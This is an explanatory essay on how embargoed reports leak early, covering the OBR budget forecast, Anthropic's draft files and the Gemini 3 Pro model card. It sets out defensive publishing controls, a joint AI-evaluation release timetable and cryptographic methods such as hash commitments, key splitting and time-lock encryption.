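The OBR's first inquiry, published on December 1, five days after the leak, found 43 successful requests from 32 internet addresses (OBR, 2025). In February 2026 the NCSC put the number of downloads at 24,701 or more.

The first inquiry didn't have the delivery network's logs. The OBR didn't own them, and requesting them through WP Engine took longer than the inquiry had. When a Cloudflare server sends a stored copy, the request never reaches the origin server, so the website's own log doesn't record it. The network's logs, obtained later, contain 22,672 full or partial downloads between 11:35 and 12:07, about 530 times as many as the first inquiry counted.

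The first inquiry also missed most of the warning signs. It found 44 failed requests, the earliest at 05:16 on November 26, when the automated program resumed after its overnight pause. Its data didn't include the hundreds of requests from the previous afternoon and evening.

The larger total, 24,701 downloads, has also caused some confusion. Storey's article for the broadcaster LBC, *Autumn Budget seen almost 25,000 times after being accidentally leaked*, says they all happened in the hour before the chancellor's speech. That can't be right, because there had been only 22,288 full downloads by 13:00, when she had been speaking for 26 minutes. City AM's *Budget documents accessed thousands of times before release* puts the number before the official release at nearly 25,000, which is also too high unless it includes partial downloads. HM Treasury described all 24,701 as full downloads.

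The NCSC doesn't explain how it reached the total. Its time-stamped counts show 20,547 full downloads before the renaming and 1,869 after, which makes 22,416. Adding the 2,125 partial downloads before the renaming gives 24,541, which is 160 short of the total. The rest may be later partial downloads. Partial downloads often come from a browser fetching a long PDF in pieces, so one reader can account for several. The safest figure for early access is therefore the 22,347 full downloads before 13:38.

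Automated services, such as search engines and apps that make link previews, probably account for 984 of those downloads. The NCSC estimated that at least 14,110 people opened the file, by counting each combination of internet address and user agent once. That method counts someone twice if they used both a phone and a laptop, and counts a whole office once if its computers are identical. It also misses everyone who received the PDF by email. An AI publisher that has to report how many people saw a leaked result should expect the same problems and be wary of giving any number in the first week.

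### The leak nobody noticed

The same weakness had exposed the previous forecast. On March 26, 2025, while the chancellor was presenting her Spring Statement, 16 requests for the forecast succeeded between 12:38 and 12:49, all from one internet provider. WhatsApp had made three of them to create previews, so someone had probably sent the link in three separate messages.

The first inquiry found one of these 16 requests, and no sign that anyone had acted on it. But Reuters had sent alerts between 12:44 and 13:01 that day, and has since said publicly that it opened the forecast early. HM Treasury found no evidence that the OBR, the Treasury or any other news organisation noticed the alerts. It suggested they went unnoticed because the chancellor was already speaking, so new figures seemed normal.

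So at least one outsider knew, eight months before anyone at the OBR did, that the method worked. The people making requests in November may well have been repeating it.

The logs went back only 12 months, so nobody can say whether guessing the address had also worked earlier. The OBR considers this less likely, since its addresses were harder to predict before October 2024. The October 2024 forecast was the first with the new kind of name, so outsiders had no earlier example to copy. March 2025 was probably the first time someone could find a forecast just by changing the date in the previous one's name. By then the OBR had been using the plugin for over two years.

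The same thing could happen to an AI company that switches to a consistent naming system for its system cards. The first card under the new system is fairly safe, but once it is published, outsiders could use its name to guess the name of the second.

### Anthropic's searchable drafts

In March 2026, people found Anthropic's unpublished drafts in the company's central file store, where uploads were public by default. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, explains that the store also required no login, so anyone with some technical knowledge could list its files and then request them without guessing their names.

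Most of the nearly 3,000 unpublished files were harmless, such as old banners and logos, but the store also held the draft announcement of Claude Mythos, laid out as a finished web page with headings and a publication date. According to Nolan, the draft said the model scored dramatically higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and set out a plan to give defenders access first. Outsiders learned both the main evaluation finding and the release plan before most defenders had received anything.

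Anthropic called the files "early drafts of content considered for publication" and said that they didn't involve its core infrastructure, customer data or security architecture. Even if that's true, the leak could still be serious, because a draft can contain the most valuable information in a release long before the company has settled the rest of the wording.

At least two researchers, Alexandre Pauwels of Cambridge and Roy Paz of the security company LayerX, found the documents separately. Anthropic closed the store on March 26, after Fortune contacted it. In its statements, Anthropic didn't say how long the store had been open or how many people had copied the files, so we can't compare this case with the NCSC's figures. A search of the store would also have looked much like ordinary traffic, because the public website used the same store. In the OBR's case, someone could have noticed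 the 534 requests for a file that didn't exist and taken them as a warning.

Finding such files is also getting easier. Nolan points out that AI coding tools can write programs that scan an entire store and pick out naming patterns a person might miss. The program that checked for the OBR's forecast needed no AI, since it only had to request the same file repeatedly. But a language model can sort through 3,000 mostly worthless files in minutes to find the one that could move share prices, which would be tedious work for a person.

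### The Gemini 3 Pro model card

Google's leak of November 18, 2025, falls somewhere between the other two. Before the launch, the model card for Gemini 3 Pro was in a folder of model cards in Google's public file storage. Someone who reposted it recorded the time as 13:16 in central Europe. Goldman (2025), in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*, reported the launch at 11:00 a.m. New York time, so the card was out at least three hours and 44 minutes early.

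Most people who shared the card were interested in how Gemini compared with its rivals, but it also contained safety results. Google DeepMind reported that the model had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set of cybersecurity tests and none of the 13 in a newer set. This met the company's alert threshold but did not reach a "critical capability level", the point at which the company thinks a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Readers could have found out how useful the model would be to hackers before Google was ready to answer questions about it.

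It is still unclear how anyone first found the card, and neither BGR nor Goldman explained where the link posted on X came from. Someone may have guessed the address. The file was named after the model, with "Model Card" at the end, and after weeks of hype many people were looking for it. Someone unsure whether the name used hyphens or underscores, "Pro" or "Pro Preview", and "Model Card" or "System Card" would have eight addresses to try, and a program could easily try them all every minute.

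Some evidence suggests that the address wasn't simply guessed. Google stored one card from mid-2025, *Gemini 2.5 Flash*, in a different folder and named it in a different style, so anyone who had copied that card's address and changed the model's name would have found nothing. Other cards may have offered a closer pattern, and a page that went live too early could also have contained the link. An outsider can't tell which happened without Google's logs.

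Google had put the leaked card at the address where it meant to publish it, and Google DeepMind's final version is at that same address. Uploading a file to its final location simplifies the launch because nobody has to move it at the last moment, but it also makes the file public immediately unless the storage blocks access until the release hour.

Removing the file had little effect here too. Kellogg posted the benchmark scores after Google had taken the file down, and about an hour later he found a copy in a web archive, still before the official launch.

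Predictable names can also help people reach a model itself. In April 2026, outsiders got access to Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's environment, helped partly by familiar naming conventions.

### Names that appear before the results

Sometimes outsiders find only a name or a date. This can still be valuable, because it tells them where to look and when.

Public certificate logs are one way people find out about results early. A website needs a certificate, a file that proves its identity to browsers and allows encrypted connections. Issuers record nearly all certificates in public logs so that site owners can spot forgeries, and each entry normally includes the site's name. If an evaluator creates a separate site for "newmodel-cyber-results" a week before publishing, the name may appear in a log the same day, and some people run programs that watch the logs for interesting names.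 The log doesn't include any of the site's content. An organisation can avoid listing each subdomain by using one certificate that covers them all.

Something like this may have happened with Antigravity, a Google product that Google DeepMind's leaked Gemini card mentioned before the product launched. In a forum thread about the card, one commenter recalled having recently seen a web address for Antigravity but didn't say where. Possible sources include a certificate log and a link in someone's code.

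Code and documentation are full of such names because developers have to prepare a product before they launch it. Before Gemini 3 came out, users spotted an entry called "gemini-3-pro-preview-11-2025" on Google's cloud platform, according to Digitpatrox's *Leak confirms Google Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana 2 could launch*. The name revealed the model, its status and the month. The title inside the leaked card included the full date, November 18, and the label "v2". In late 2025 Apple launched a redesigned App Store website with its debugging files still active, and Nolan reports that this let anyone with a browser read the site's internal code. Such code can mention products and pages that aren't public yet.

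A model's name in code is weaker evidence than a document, because companies rename and drop models, and a test entry may never become a product. But someone who finds the name and release month in a cloud platform entry can combine them with the web address format used for the last release, and then has nearly everything needed to start watching for the card.

### Search indexes, archives and previews

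If a search engine's crawler reaches an unpublished page, perhaps through a sitemap like the one that revealed Apple's iPhone names in 2018, the search engine may add the page to its index, and anyone can then find it by searching for words in it. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from certain addresses. It is a poor place to list a secret folder because the file is public and crawlers don't have to obey it.

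Web archives mostly matter after somebody else has found the file. A copy of the OBR's forecast appeared in the Internet Archive at 12:07, the same minute the developer renamed the original. Someone who had the link could have asked the archive to save it, since anyone can submit a web address and more than 10,000 IP addresses had downloaded the forecast by then. This is a simpler explanation than the first inquiry's, which was that the file had briefly become visible to search engines during the rush to remove it. An archive can also preserve old web addresses, so someone who missed the last release can still study how the publisher names its files.

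Link previews leave better records than the other routes, because many apps identify themselves when they fetch a page. By 13:38 on the day of the leak, the NCSC had counted these requests for the OBR's forecast:

| App | Requests |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 298 |
| Mastodon | 138 |
| iMessage | 137 |
| Bluesky | 57 |
| Snapchat | 52 |
| Facebook | 39 |
| Microsoft Teams | 35 |
| X | 28 |
| Discord | 17 |
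| Slack | 5 |
| Telegram | 3 |

These 809 requests show roughly how the link spread, but they're a poor measure of how many people shared it. Mastodon consists of many separate servers, and each may fetch its own preview of the same post. In other apps, forwarding a link may not produce a new request. The figures suggest that people shared the link at least as much in private messages as in public posts. A publisher that watched only social media for leaks would have missed much of the sharing.

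The two earliest previews, from Teams and WhatsApp, are probably the most interesting because they show that somebody was already sharing the link when almost nobody knew the file was available. They appeared before or around the time of the first Reuters alert, when there had been only 13 downloads.

### Predictable and unprotected

The OBR's web address followed a pattern, and the date of the Budget was public. Google's file had an obvious name, and the month of the launch was visible on Google's cloud platform. A publisher can't remove all of this predictability, because readers need to know when to expect an important release and sensible file names make old reports easier to find.

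Publishers can make a web address practically impossible to guess by including ten random letters, which have 26^10, or about 141 trillion, possible combinations. At 1,000 guesses a second, finding the right one would take over 2,200 years on average. A random address would have stopped the program that waited for the OBR's forecast, but it wouldn't have helped Anthropic, because outsiders could search its store. It also stops protecting the results once someone shares the link.

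The more serious problem was that the files were already online, protected only by their addresses. Guessing an address does no harm if the server refuses to send the file before the release hour. OBR staff believed the server would do this but apparently never tested it by requesting the file from an ordinary computer without logging in. The automated program made that request 520 times before the upload and received the forecast soon after it.

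## Building a publishing system that holds until the release hour

If the OBR's developer had kept the forecast on an internal computer until the chancellor finished speaking, the program could have requested it all morning without receiving it. Keeping the file off every public system is the strongest control a publisher has. The weaker controls are for publishers that can't do this or want a second barrier in case it fails.

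### The controls in order of strength

| Control | Stops someone guessing the address? | Stops a search of the file store? | Stops a forwarded link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the file off public systems until the release hour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make the server check permission | Yes, if it checks at the file's real address | Yes, if it also hides the list of files | Yes |
| Use a link with a start time | Yes, if the file has no other open address | Only if the store is private | Yes, until the start time |
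| Give the file a random name | Yes | No | No |
| Ask crawlers to stay away (robots.txt) | No | No | No |

None of these controls stops a person who already has an advance copy.

The simplest way to keep a file off public systems before release is to upload it by hand at the release hour. A larger publisher can write a program that holds the report on an internal system and copies it to the website at the set time. The internal system has to be separate from the website, unlike the store Anthropic used for both its drafts and its public website.

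The drawback is that the delivery network has no copies yet when readers rush in at the release hour. If half a million requests for a 5-megabyte report reached the origin server in the first minute, it would have to send 2.5 terabytes, far more than an ordinary server can. But a publisher can usually set the network to fetch one copy per location while other readers there wait a moment. With 300 locations, the origin server would send only 1.5 gigabytes.

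A publisher that puts files on a public system before release should make the server refuse every request from people without permission, including requests that go straight to the file, like those made at the OBR. The delivery network has to apply the same check. Otherwise, it may store a copy when a reviewer with permission opens the file, then send that copy to someone without it.

A link can also carry its own start time. The server uses a secret key to compute a short code from the file's address and the start time, and the link contains both the time and the code. When someone opens the link, the server recomputes the code and refuses the request if the codes differ or the start time hasn't come. If a reader changes 20:30 to 19:30 in the link, the code no longer matches. The publisher can therefore send the link to 200 journalists a day early, and it will start working for all of them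 at once. But anyone who steals the key can make a link that works immediately. Many storage services offer links that have an expiry time but no start time, so they work as soon as the publisher creates them.

A random name only makes a test page's address hard to find. A robots.txt file doesn't hide the address, though it can help keep the page out of search results.

### How much a random name helps

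The OBR's October 2024 file name ended in "Oct_2024", as the BBC noted, while the March 2025 name spelled out the month. Someone who had seen both would have had two names to try for the next one, "Nov_2025" and "November_2025". Someone who knew only the year would have had 23, since May is the same in both styles. Trying all 23 at one request every 70 seconds would take about 27 minutes.

A 128-bit random name (32 hexadecimal characters) has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. At a billion guesses a second, finding the right one would take about 5 × 10^21 years on average. At 120 guesses a second, roughly the peak rate of requests for the OBR's forecast, guessing even a 64-bit name would take 2.4 billion years on average.

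These figures assume that a computer picks the name at random. Some systems instead compute a scrambled-looking code from the document's title. Anyone who knows the method can compute the codes for all 23 likely titles, so the long name is no harder to guess than the short one. GOV.UK, the UK government's shared website, avoids the OBR's old problem by including a long identifier in the address. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published there in October, still has the month and year in its file name, but changing the month in an older address wouldn't be enough to find it.

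People can still accidentally reveal a random name. An evaluator who emails the link to a web designer leaves the address in two mail systems. If the designer pastes it into a chat, a link preview may expose it too. The server and the delivery network also log the address each time someone opens the page, including colleagues checking it before the release, and anyone who can read those logs can see it.

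Limiting how often each visitor can make requests helps against people who need millions of guesses, but does almost nothing against someone who knows the file's URL and is waiting for it to appear. If the OBR had allowed each IP address only one request an hour, the program could still have checked every 15 minutes, because it used four addresses. The developer uploaded the forecast about two hours early, and the program could have found it seven and a half minutes later on average. The limit would also have locked out most people in any office that shares one IP address.

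### What the NCSC recommended to the OBR

The NCSC considered four options for future forecasts and divided the first into three.

| Option | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Keep the plugin, turn off "Redirect to file" and use its timer | Quickest and cheapest | A bug or update could expose the file, and nothing stops an administrator entering the wrong date |
| 1b. Use a different plugin | Cheap | Similar risks, and the NCSC hadn't examined any of the alternatives |
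| 1c. Hold the report on an internal system that uploads it at the right time | The report stays off the website until then | Someone has to build it, maintain it and test it before each release |
| 2. Keep the report with a cloud storage provider | Well-understood access controls | Complex settings that staff could get wrong, and a second supplier that could fail |
| 3. Build a new website | Can meet every requirement | Large continuing cost, and almost certainly too late for the next forecast |
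| 4. Use GOV.UK | Designed for embargoed documents and run by a central team | Moving the whole OBR site would take a lot of work |

The NCSC recommended GOV.UK. The OBR, which employed 55 people in March 2026, has no dedicated IT staff, so the NCSC wanted a system that was secure by default and needed little maintenance. It thought the two plugin options were too risky, and that options 1c, 2 and 3 would probably require a larger IT team.

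The NCSC was probably right to prefer a slightly weaker control that specialists look after every day. Option 1c looks technically stronger, since it keeps the report off the website altogether, but a small organisation might build it with a contractor's help, use it twice a year and discover on Budget day that an update had broken it.

GOV.UK also makes it harder for one person to cause an accident. Its guidance *Creating and updating pages* explains that staff can limit access to a draft and schedule it for a set time. According to *Publish standard content types*, someone with editor permissions then publishes or schedules the draft, and can later cancel the schedule. In rare cases an editor can "force publish" their own draft without a review. In November 2025, by contrast, the OBR's whole publication process depended on one outside web developer, as the first inquiry found and The Spectator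 reported.

Independence was the original reason for having a separate website, but the NCSC left that question to the OBR. Dunn (2026), in *Rachel Reeves is pretending everything is absolutely fine*, joked that the impression of an independent auditor is perhaps diminished "if you let Reeves publish her own exam results". HM Treasury had already said that the arrangement shouldn't reduce the OBR's independence and wouldn't show the Treasury anything it didn't already know. That addresses the worry about early access, since the Treasury sees the forecast beforehand, but it doesn't fully address the worry about control, because whoever operates the website could also delay a document or take it down.

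The OBR has moved its main forecast to GOV.UK, where the Treasury published the March 2026 edition on its behalf under an agreed protocol. The OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) says that future market-sensitive publications will also go there. Its non-executive members wrote that outsiders' methods had become more sophisticated and that matching them wasn't cost-efficient for a small organisation. In a notice published with its response to the leak on June 25, the OBR (2026) said it was using both GOV.UK and its own website for the time being.

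The OBR also stopped publishing the full timetable of its forecast in advance. It announced the date of the October 28, 2026 forecast months ahead but held back the detailed timetable until publication day. It released that forecast on GOV.UK too, and hasn't settled on a permanent arrangement. In a survey of its readers, the OBR describes GOV.UK and a separate OBR website as the two main options, and its staff will use the answers to help decide.

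### What an AI company or small evaluator could use

GOV.UK isn't open to AI companies or charities, so they need another way to get the same protection.

A large AI company has the engineers that the OBR lacked and can build option 1c. The company would keep drafts in a private store and released files in a public one. Only the release program would have permission to copy a file from the private store to the public one, and only after two people had approved the file and the release time. An employee who forgot a setting would then delay a system card instead of exposing it.

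A small evaluator could rent private cloud storage, as in option 2. It should use a separate account for unreleased reports and block public access to the whole account, so that a mistake with one file can't expose that file. At the release hour, someone copies the report to the public website. The NCSC warned that the publisher must change the access settings at that moment, because a report already open at the cloud provider is no safer than one open on the publisher's own site.

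For a single PDF, the evaluator may not need any of this. One person can keep the report on an encrypted laptop and upload it at the release hour while a colleague checks that it opens. Readers may have to wait a couple of minutes for the upload. The evaluator must also keep the text out of the website's draft pages before the release hour.

The evaluator shouldn't publish the only copy on the developer's website. Even if their contract carefully limits the developer's right to delay publication, the developer could miss the release hour and cite technical reasons, or correct the text without asking. A preprint server, which hosts research papers before journals review them, is also a poor place for the first copy, because its operators usually decide when new papers appear.

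### Noticing that someone is looking

An alert on the first request for the OBR's missing forecast would have gone off a little over 20 hours before anyone downloaded it. One request might just come from a journalist, so the OBR could have set the alert to go off only after five requests for the same missing file within ten minutes. The automated program would have triggered that alert by about 16:30, still 19 hours before the first download.

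Every public website gets requests for files that don't exist, mostly from programs looking for common weaknesses, so the alert should cover only a short list of file names that outsiders would guess, such as last year's name with the new month. The list is useful even if the real file has a random name or is on another system, because requests for those names show that somebody is looking for the results and roughly how hard they are trying.

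An alert wouldn't have helped the OBR much unless someone had known how to respond. Its staff believed WordPress would protect the file, so they might have read the message and carried on. The instructions should tell whoever receives the alert to stop all uploads and test the website from outside.

The publisher needs a more urgent alert for any *successful* request before the release hour, and the NCSC recommended this sort of monitoring. The OBR learned of its leak from a journalist, about eight minutes after the first download. A program that blocked access to the file after the first download could have prevented most of the later ones, though that one copy may have been enough to make the figures news.

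### Tests, logs and stored copies

A publisher should test its website with a harmless file some days before it uploads the real report. A staff member uploads a dummy report with the same folder, settings and scheduled release. Before the release time, someone else tries to open the file at its direct address, using a logged-out phone outside the office network. If the dummy opens, the real report would too. Testing with the real report is a bad idea because, if it opened, a copy would stay on the delivery network.

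The test should continue past the scheduled time to check that the file also appears on time. If someone requests the address a minute before the release, the delivery network may store the "not found" response and keep sending it afterwards. The publisher can set the network not to store such responses.

Software updates can undo all of this, so the NCSC advised retesting before every publication if the OBR stayed with a plugin. It also recommended testing whichever option the OBR chose.

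The OBR's logs went back only 12 months, which is too short for a document that comes out once or twice a year. For a yearly report, 25 months would cover the last two releases and leave a month to investigate. The logs contain readers' internet addresses, which are personal data in many countries, so it makes sense to keep only the requests for sensitive files for the full 25 months. The publisher should also record who changes the website's settings.

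The contract with the website's supplier should let the publisher get the content delivery network's logs within hours and directly delete a file from all of the network's servers. The OBR could do neither. If a supplier won't agree, the publisher can open its own account with the network. The publisher should then practise deleting a dummy file and check from several countries that the file has gone.

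### A timetable for a joint release

Suppose a developer in San Francisco, an evaluator in New York and a government institute in London have tested a model together. They have agreed on the findings and want to publish them on all three websites on Wednesday, November 3, 2027. The developer's shares trade in New York.

They choose 20:30 UTC, which is 16:30 in New York, half an hour after regular trading ends. Investors then have three and a half hours before the Tokyo exchange opens and 17 hours before New York's does. Fast readers still have an advantage, because some shares trade outside regular hours and prediction markets never close, but most people get an evening to read the report. The drawback is that officials in London have to work late, and European security teams get the news at night. If the report contained an urgent warning for those teams, a morning release would be better.

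London's clocks go back on October 31 and New York's on November 7, so for that week the two cities are four hours apart instead of the usual five. If the institute schedules its page for 21:30 London time, the page will appear on time in a rehearsal on October 27 but an hour late on November 3. A New York employee who subtracts the usual five hours from the correct London time, 20:30, will publish at 15:30, while the stock exchange is still open. All three organisations should therefore use UTC whenever they write down a time or enter one into a system.

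| Time (UTC) | Step | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Wed, Oct 20 | Agree on the release hour, name a release lead and a deputy, and list every system and supplier that will hold the text | All three |
| Fri, Oct 22 | Upload dummy files and try to open each other's from outside | Web teams |
| Mon, Oct 25 | Practise deleting files from the delivery networks, and tell suppliers how much traffic to expect | Web teams |
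| Wed, Oct 27, 20:30 | Rehearse the full release with a dummy report, then again with a stop five minutes before the hour | All three |
| Fri, Oct 29 | Freeze the text, give it a version number and allow only corrections of fact | Evaluator |
| Mon, Nov 1 | Check every schedule after the London clock change, repeat the outside test and turn on the alerts | Web teams |
| Wed, Nov 3, 19:30 | Hold a call to confirm the release or stop it | Release lead |
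| 20:25 | Last chance to stop | Release lead |
| 20:30 | Copy the report to the three public websites | Release programs, with a person watching each |
| 20:31 | Open the other two copies from outside and compare version numbers | All three |
| Thu, Nov 4, 15:00 | Publish any corrections together, save the logs and look for early requests | All three |

The three organisations can write their own press releases, but they should all publish the same report file. If each prepares its own version, someone will correct a score in two versions and forget the third. Freezing the text early also means the web teams don't have to rush. On the day of the leak, OBR staff were still sending files to the developer at 11:53, less than 45 minutes before the chancellor began speaking.

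The web teams should plan for far more readers than last time. The OBR's hosting company had added capacity by 05:10 on Budget day, but the site still struggled. The November 2025 forecast drew over 450,000 hits, more than double the previous record of 208,000. The leak caused some of that interest, but a surprising AI result could attract just as much. Since the three websites carry the same file, readers can try another if one is slow. A short text summary hosted by a fourth supplier would help if all three fail.

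Only the release lead can stop the release, so everyone knows whose decision it is. If the lead doesn't answer the phone, the deputy decides. The lead should come from the evaluator, because otherwise this power could easily become the kind of veto that evaluators' contracts try to avoid. The three organisations should agree beforehand on what justifies a stop, such as a wrong number that changes a conclusion or a newly discovered weakness that the report would expose. A stop lasts at most 24 hours unless all three extend it.

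They also need a rule for when one website fails at 20:30. The other two should publish anyway, and the third can link to them. If everyone waited for the slowest website, a fault on the developer's website would delay the evaluator's findings.

### What these precautions cost

Adding suppliers and steps creates more ways for publication to go wrong. If each of the three websites independently has a 2% chance of publishing late, the chance that at least one is late is about 6%. A second approval can also cause delays. *Editing documents scheduled for publication* (2013), an early guide for GOV.UK's users, warned that a scheduled page wouldn't appear on time unless an editor had also reviewed and published it. A publisher that adds such a rule has to make sure an editor is at work that day.

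Publishing ten minutes late is usually much less harmful than leaking ten minutes early. The exception is a warning about an attack in progress, which should go out by phone and email without waiting for a rehearsal.

The joint timetable might take several people a few days each, which is too much time for a small evaluator to give every report. It could use the full procedure only for the one or two reports a year that outsiders would profit from seeing early. For the rest, it can keep the PDF on a laptop until the release hour and ask a colleague to check the page afterwards.

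## Sealing results with cryptography

A report on an encrypted laptop is safe from people who guess web addresses, but readers must trust that nobody changed it before release. Cryptography lets a publisher prove that a report hasn't changed, hand it out before anyone can read it, or set it to open at a fixed time without anyone's help.

### Publishing a hash first

A commitment is a short published code that fixes a document's content without revealing it. To make one, the publisher uses a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a code of fixed length called a hash. Changing one comma gives a completely different hash. With a modern function such as SHA-3, nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the document, or to find two documents with the same hash.

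An evaluator can hash its finished report and publish only the hash until the release hour. Once the report is published, anyone can hash it and check that the two hashes match.

A published hash doesn't keep a result secret if the hashed content is easy to guess. Suppose the evaluator hashes only a score, such as 71.4%. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, from 0.0 to 100.0, so a trader can hash all of them on a laptop in well under a second and see which one matches. A result like "7 of 10 attempts" has only 11 possible values.

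The evaluator can fix this by hashing the score together with a random 256-bit value and keeping that value secret until the release hour. The trader would then also have to guess the random value from about 1.2 × 10^77 possibilities. The evaluator still can't change the score from 71.4% to 81.4% later, because it would need to find another random value that gives the same hash, which is also infeasible.

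A long report is harder to guess, but it should include a random value too. An engineer who has read a draft with only the score left blank again has just 1,001 versions to try.

Commitments could also show how much a developer's review changed a report. Suppose the report has 20 sections. Before the developer sees the draft, the evaluator hashes each section with its own random value and publishes the 20 hashes. If the review changes two sections, the evaluator can publish the other 18 with their random values, and readers can check that those match the draft. Readers can also see that two sections changed, but not their original text. The evaluator could show the original versions of those two sections to the expert who settles disputes. The evaluator should also explain ordinary corrections, since fixing a typo breaks the match just as removing a finding does.

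### The hashes in Anthropic's Mythos post

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it couldn't describe most of the software flaws the model had found, because over 99% of them were still unpatched. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead published 15 hashes of reports and working attacks in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

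In July 2026 the post still showed all 15 as hashes. This doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its promise, because the 135 days ended on August 20 for a flaw reported on April 7, the day of the post, and later for any flaw reported after that. But one of the hashes still unopened in the post covered a flaw that had been public since the morning of April 7.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the hashes prove nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty". Until Anthropic releases the files, readers know only that it has 15 of them and can't change them without anyone noticing. The labels beside the hashes revealed more than the hashes did. From one label, attackers could learn that someone had found a way past a smartphone's lock screen.

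Anthropic later set up a much larger public list of hashes. By November 2, 2026, the list had 7,349 entries, each a commitment to the details of one flaw. Anthropic first shows only the hash and a date, adds the severity once it has told the software's maintainers about the flaw, and names the project when the disclosure period ends. These entries don't open the April hashes, because Anthropic makes them by hashing documents in a new format with a different version of SHA-3.

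Anthropic warns that the commitment dates on the list come from its own records and may be earlier than the dates it computed the hashes. One entry concerns Botan, an encryption library that accepted forged certificates. *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* (2026) gives March 28 as the commitment date, but the document behind the hash contains a creation time of May 14, so that exact document can't have existed in March.

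A hash proves only that a file existed by the time somebody else could see the hash. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that Anthropic first published its list of hashes on May 22, more than six weeks after the fix for the Botan flaw came out. The list therefore can't prove that Anthropic knew about that flaw before the public did. An evaluator that wants a reliable date should send its hash to several outsiders on the day it computes the hash, or save the page showing it in a public web archive.

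A publisher can also commit to many claims and open only the ones that turn out well. Anthropic limits this by never removing a hash, so readers can count the entries it abandons. In September, Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries and 202 fixed flaws among 2,736 entries, and took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real. This is fairly weak evidence because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry also counts as withdrawn if someone edits its details, which creates a new hash. An entry withdrawn before it is opened shows no reason, so outsiders can't tell an edit from a mistake.

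A hash also doesn't force anyone to reveal the sealed result on time. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports that in June, ten flaws had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without being revealed. By September, Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, each time in bulk.

Anthropic lists the fields it hashes for each flaw, and none of them is a random value. The long technical descriptions probably make guessing impractical, but someone with a leaked copy could confirm it was genuine. Adding a random field would take almost no effort.

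### An encrypted file now, the key later

A commitment gives readers nothing to read until the release hour, when they all have to download the report at once. The publisher can avoid this rush by sending out the report early in encrypted form:

1. A computer picks a random 256-bit key, which is 64 characters long when written in digits and the letters a to f.
2. The publisher encrypts the report with that key and lets everyone download the encrypted file, perhaps two days early.
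3. At the release hour it publishes the key on its website, on social media and by email.
4. Readers enter the key and open the copy they already have.

Suppose the release includes a gigabyte of test transcripts. A trading firm with a one-gigabit connection could download it in 8 seconds, while a reporter on a 10-megabit connection would need over 13 minutes. If both already have the encrypted file, they only need to download the 64-character key, which takes either of them a fraction of a second. The firm's software will still read the results faster than the reporter, but the firm will no longer have a 13-minute head start from its faster connection.

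The publisher's servers also carry much less load. Half a million people downloading the key would use about 32 megabytes, excluding connection overhead, instead of the terabytes needed for the full report. If the website fails, anyone who has the key can read it out over the phone.

That also makes the key easy to leak. Leaking an ordinary advance copy means getting a whole file to other people, but the key fits in a text message and opens every copy. WikiLeaks once used an encrypted file in this way, and *Time-lock encryption* points out that the arrangement is fine only for people who completely trust the key holder. The key holder could also lose the key, and then nobody could open the file.

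The publisher can't take back the encrypted file once people have downloaded it. If the publisher finds a wrong score the night before the release, it can send a corrected file encrypted with a new key and never publish the old key, but the old file stays on thousands of computers. Working attack code that should never become public therefore doesn't belong in the file, however good the encryption is.

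Even without the key, outsiders can see the file's name and size. If the file is three times as long as last year's, they may infer that the evaluator found something. The publisher can use a generic name and pad every file to a standard size with meaningless data.

Encryption alone doesn't guarantee that everyone reads the same report, because some common methods let a dishonest publisher build one file that decrypts to different texts under two keys. Publishing a commitment to the report with the encrypted file prevents this, because only one text will match the commitment.

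### Splitting the key

A publisher can split the report's decryption key among five people so that any three of them can rebuild it. No one can then leak the report by opening it alone, and it can still be opened if two of the five are unavailable.

The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the key is the number 7. The publisher picks two more numbers at random, say 4 and 2, and uses them to write the curve

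*f*(*x*) = 7 + 4*x* + 2*x*².

The five holders receive the values of the curve at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 13, 23, 37, 55 and 77. The key is the value at 0. If the first three holders combine their numbers, they get 3 × 13 − 3 × 23 + 37 = 7. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Two holders can't find the key, because parabolas through their points can have any value at 0. A real system does this arithmetic with remainders after division by a huge prime number, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

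If each holder independently has a 1% chance of leaking their share, the chance that at least three leak theirs is about 1 in 100,000. If each has a 5% chance of being unreachable at the release hour, the chance that too few are available is about 0.1%. With a single holder, those risks would be 1% and 5%. As with advance copies, the improvement is smaller if the holders share an office or a server.

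The choice of holders also determines who can block the release. Opening the report takes three of the five shares, so any three holders can block it by withholding theirs. If the report is about a developer, that developer and two organisations that depend on it for money or access shouldn't hold three of the shares. A better mix would be an evaluator, the developer, a government institute, a university and a newspaper.

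The key can still leak when it is created and when it is rebuilt. Whoever creates the key has all of it before splitting it, so they should create and split it on a computer with no network connection, then erase it. Someone who collects three shares just before the release hour will also have the whole key. The holders can avoid this by each publishing their own share at the release hour, so that everyone can rebuild the key at the same time. A holder might publish a wrong share by mistake or on purpose, but readers can catch this if the publisher posted a hash of every share beforehand.

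### Puzzles that take time to solve

All of these arrangements need people to act at the release hour. In a 1993 mailing list post, Timothy May suggested encryption that opens by itself at a later time, though his version relied on a trusted third party. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) aimed for a message that nobody could read before a set time, "not even the sender".

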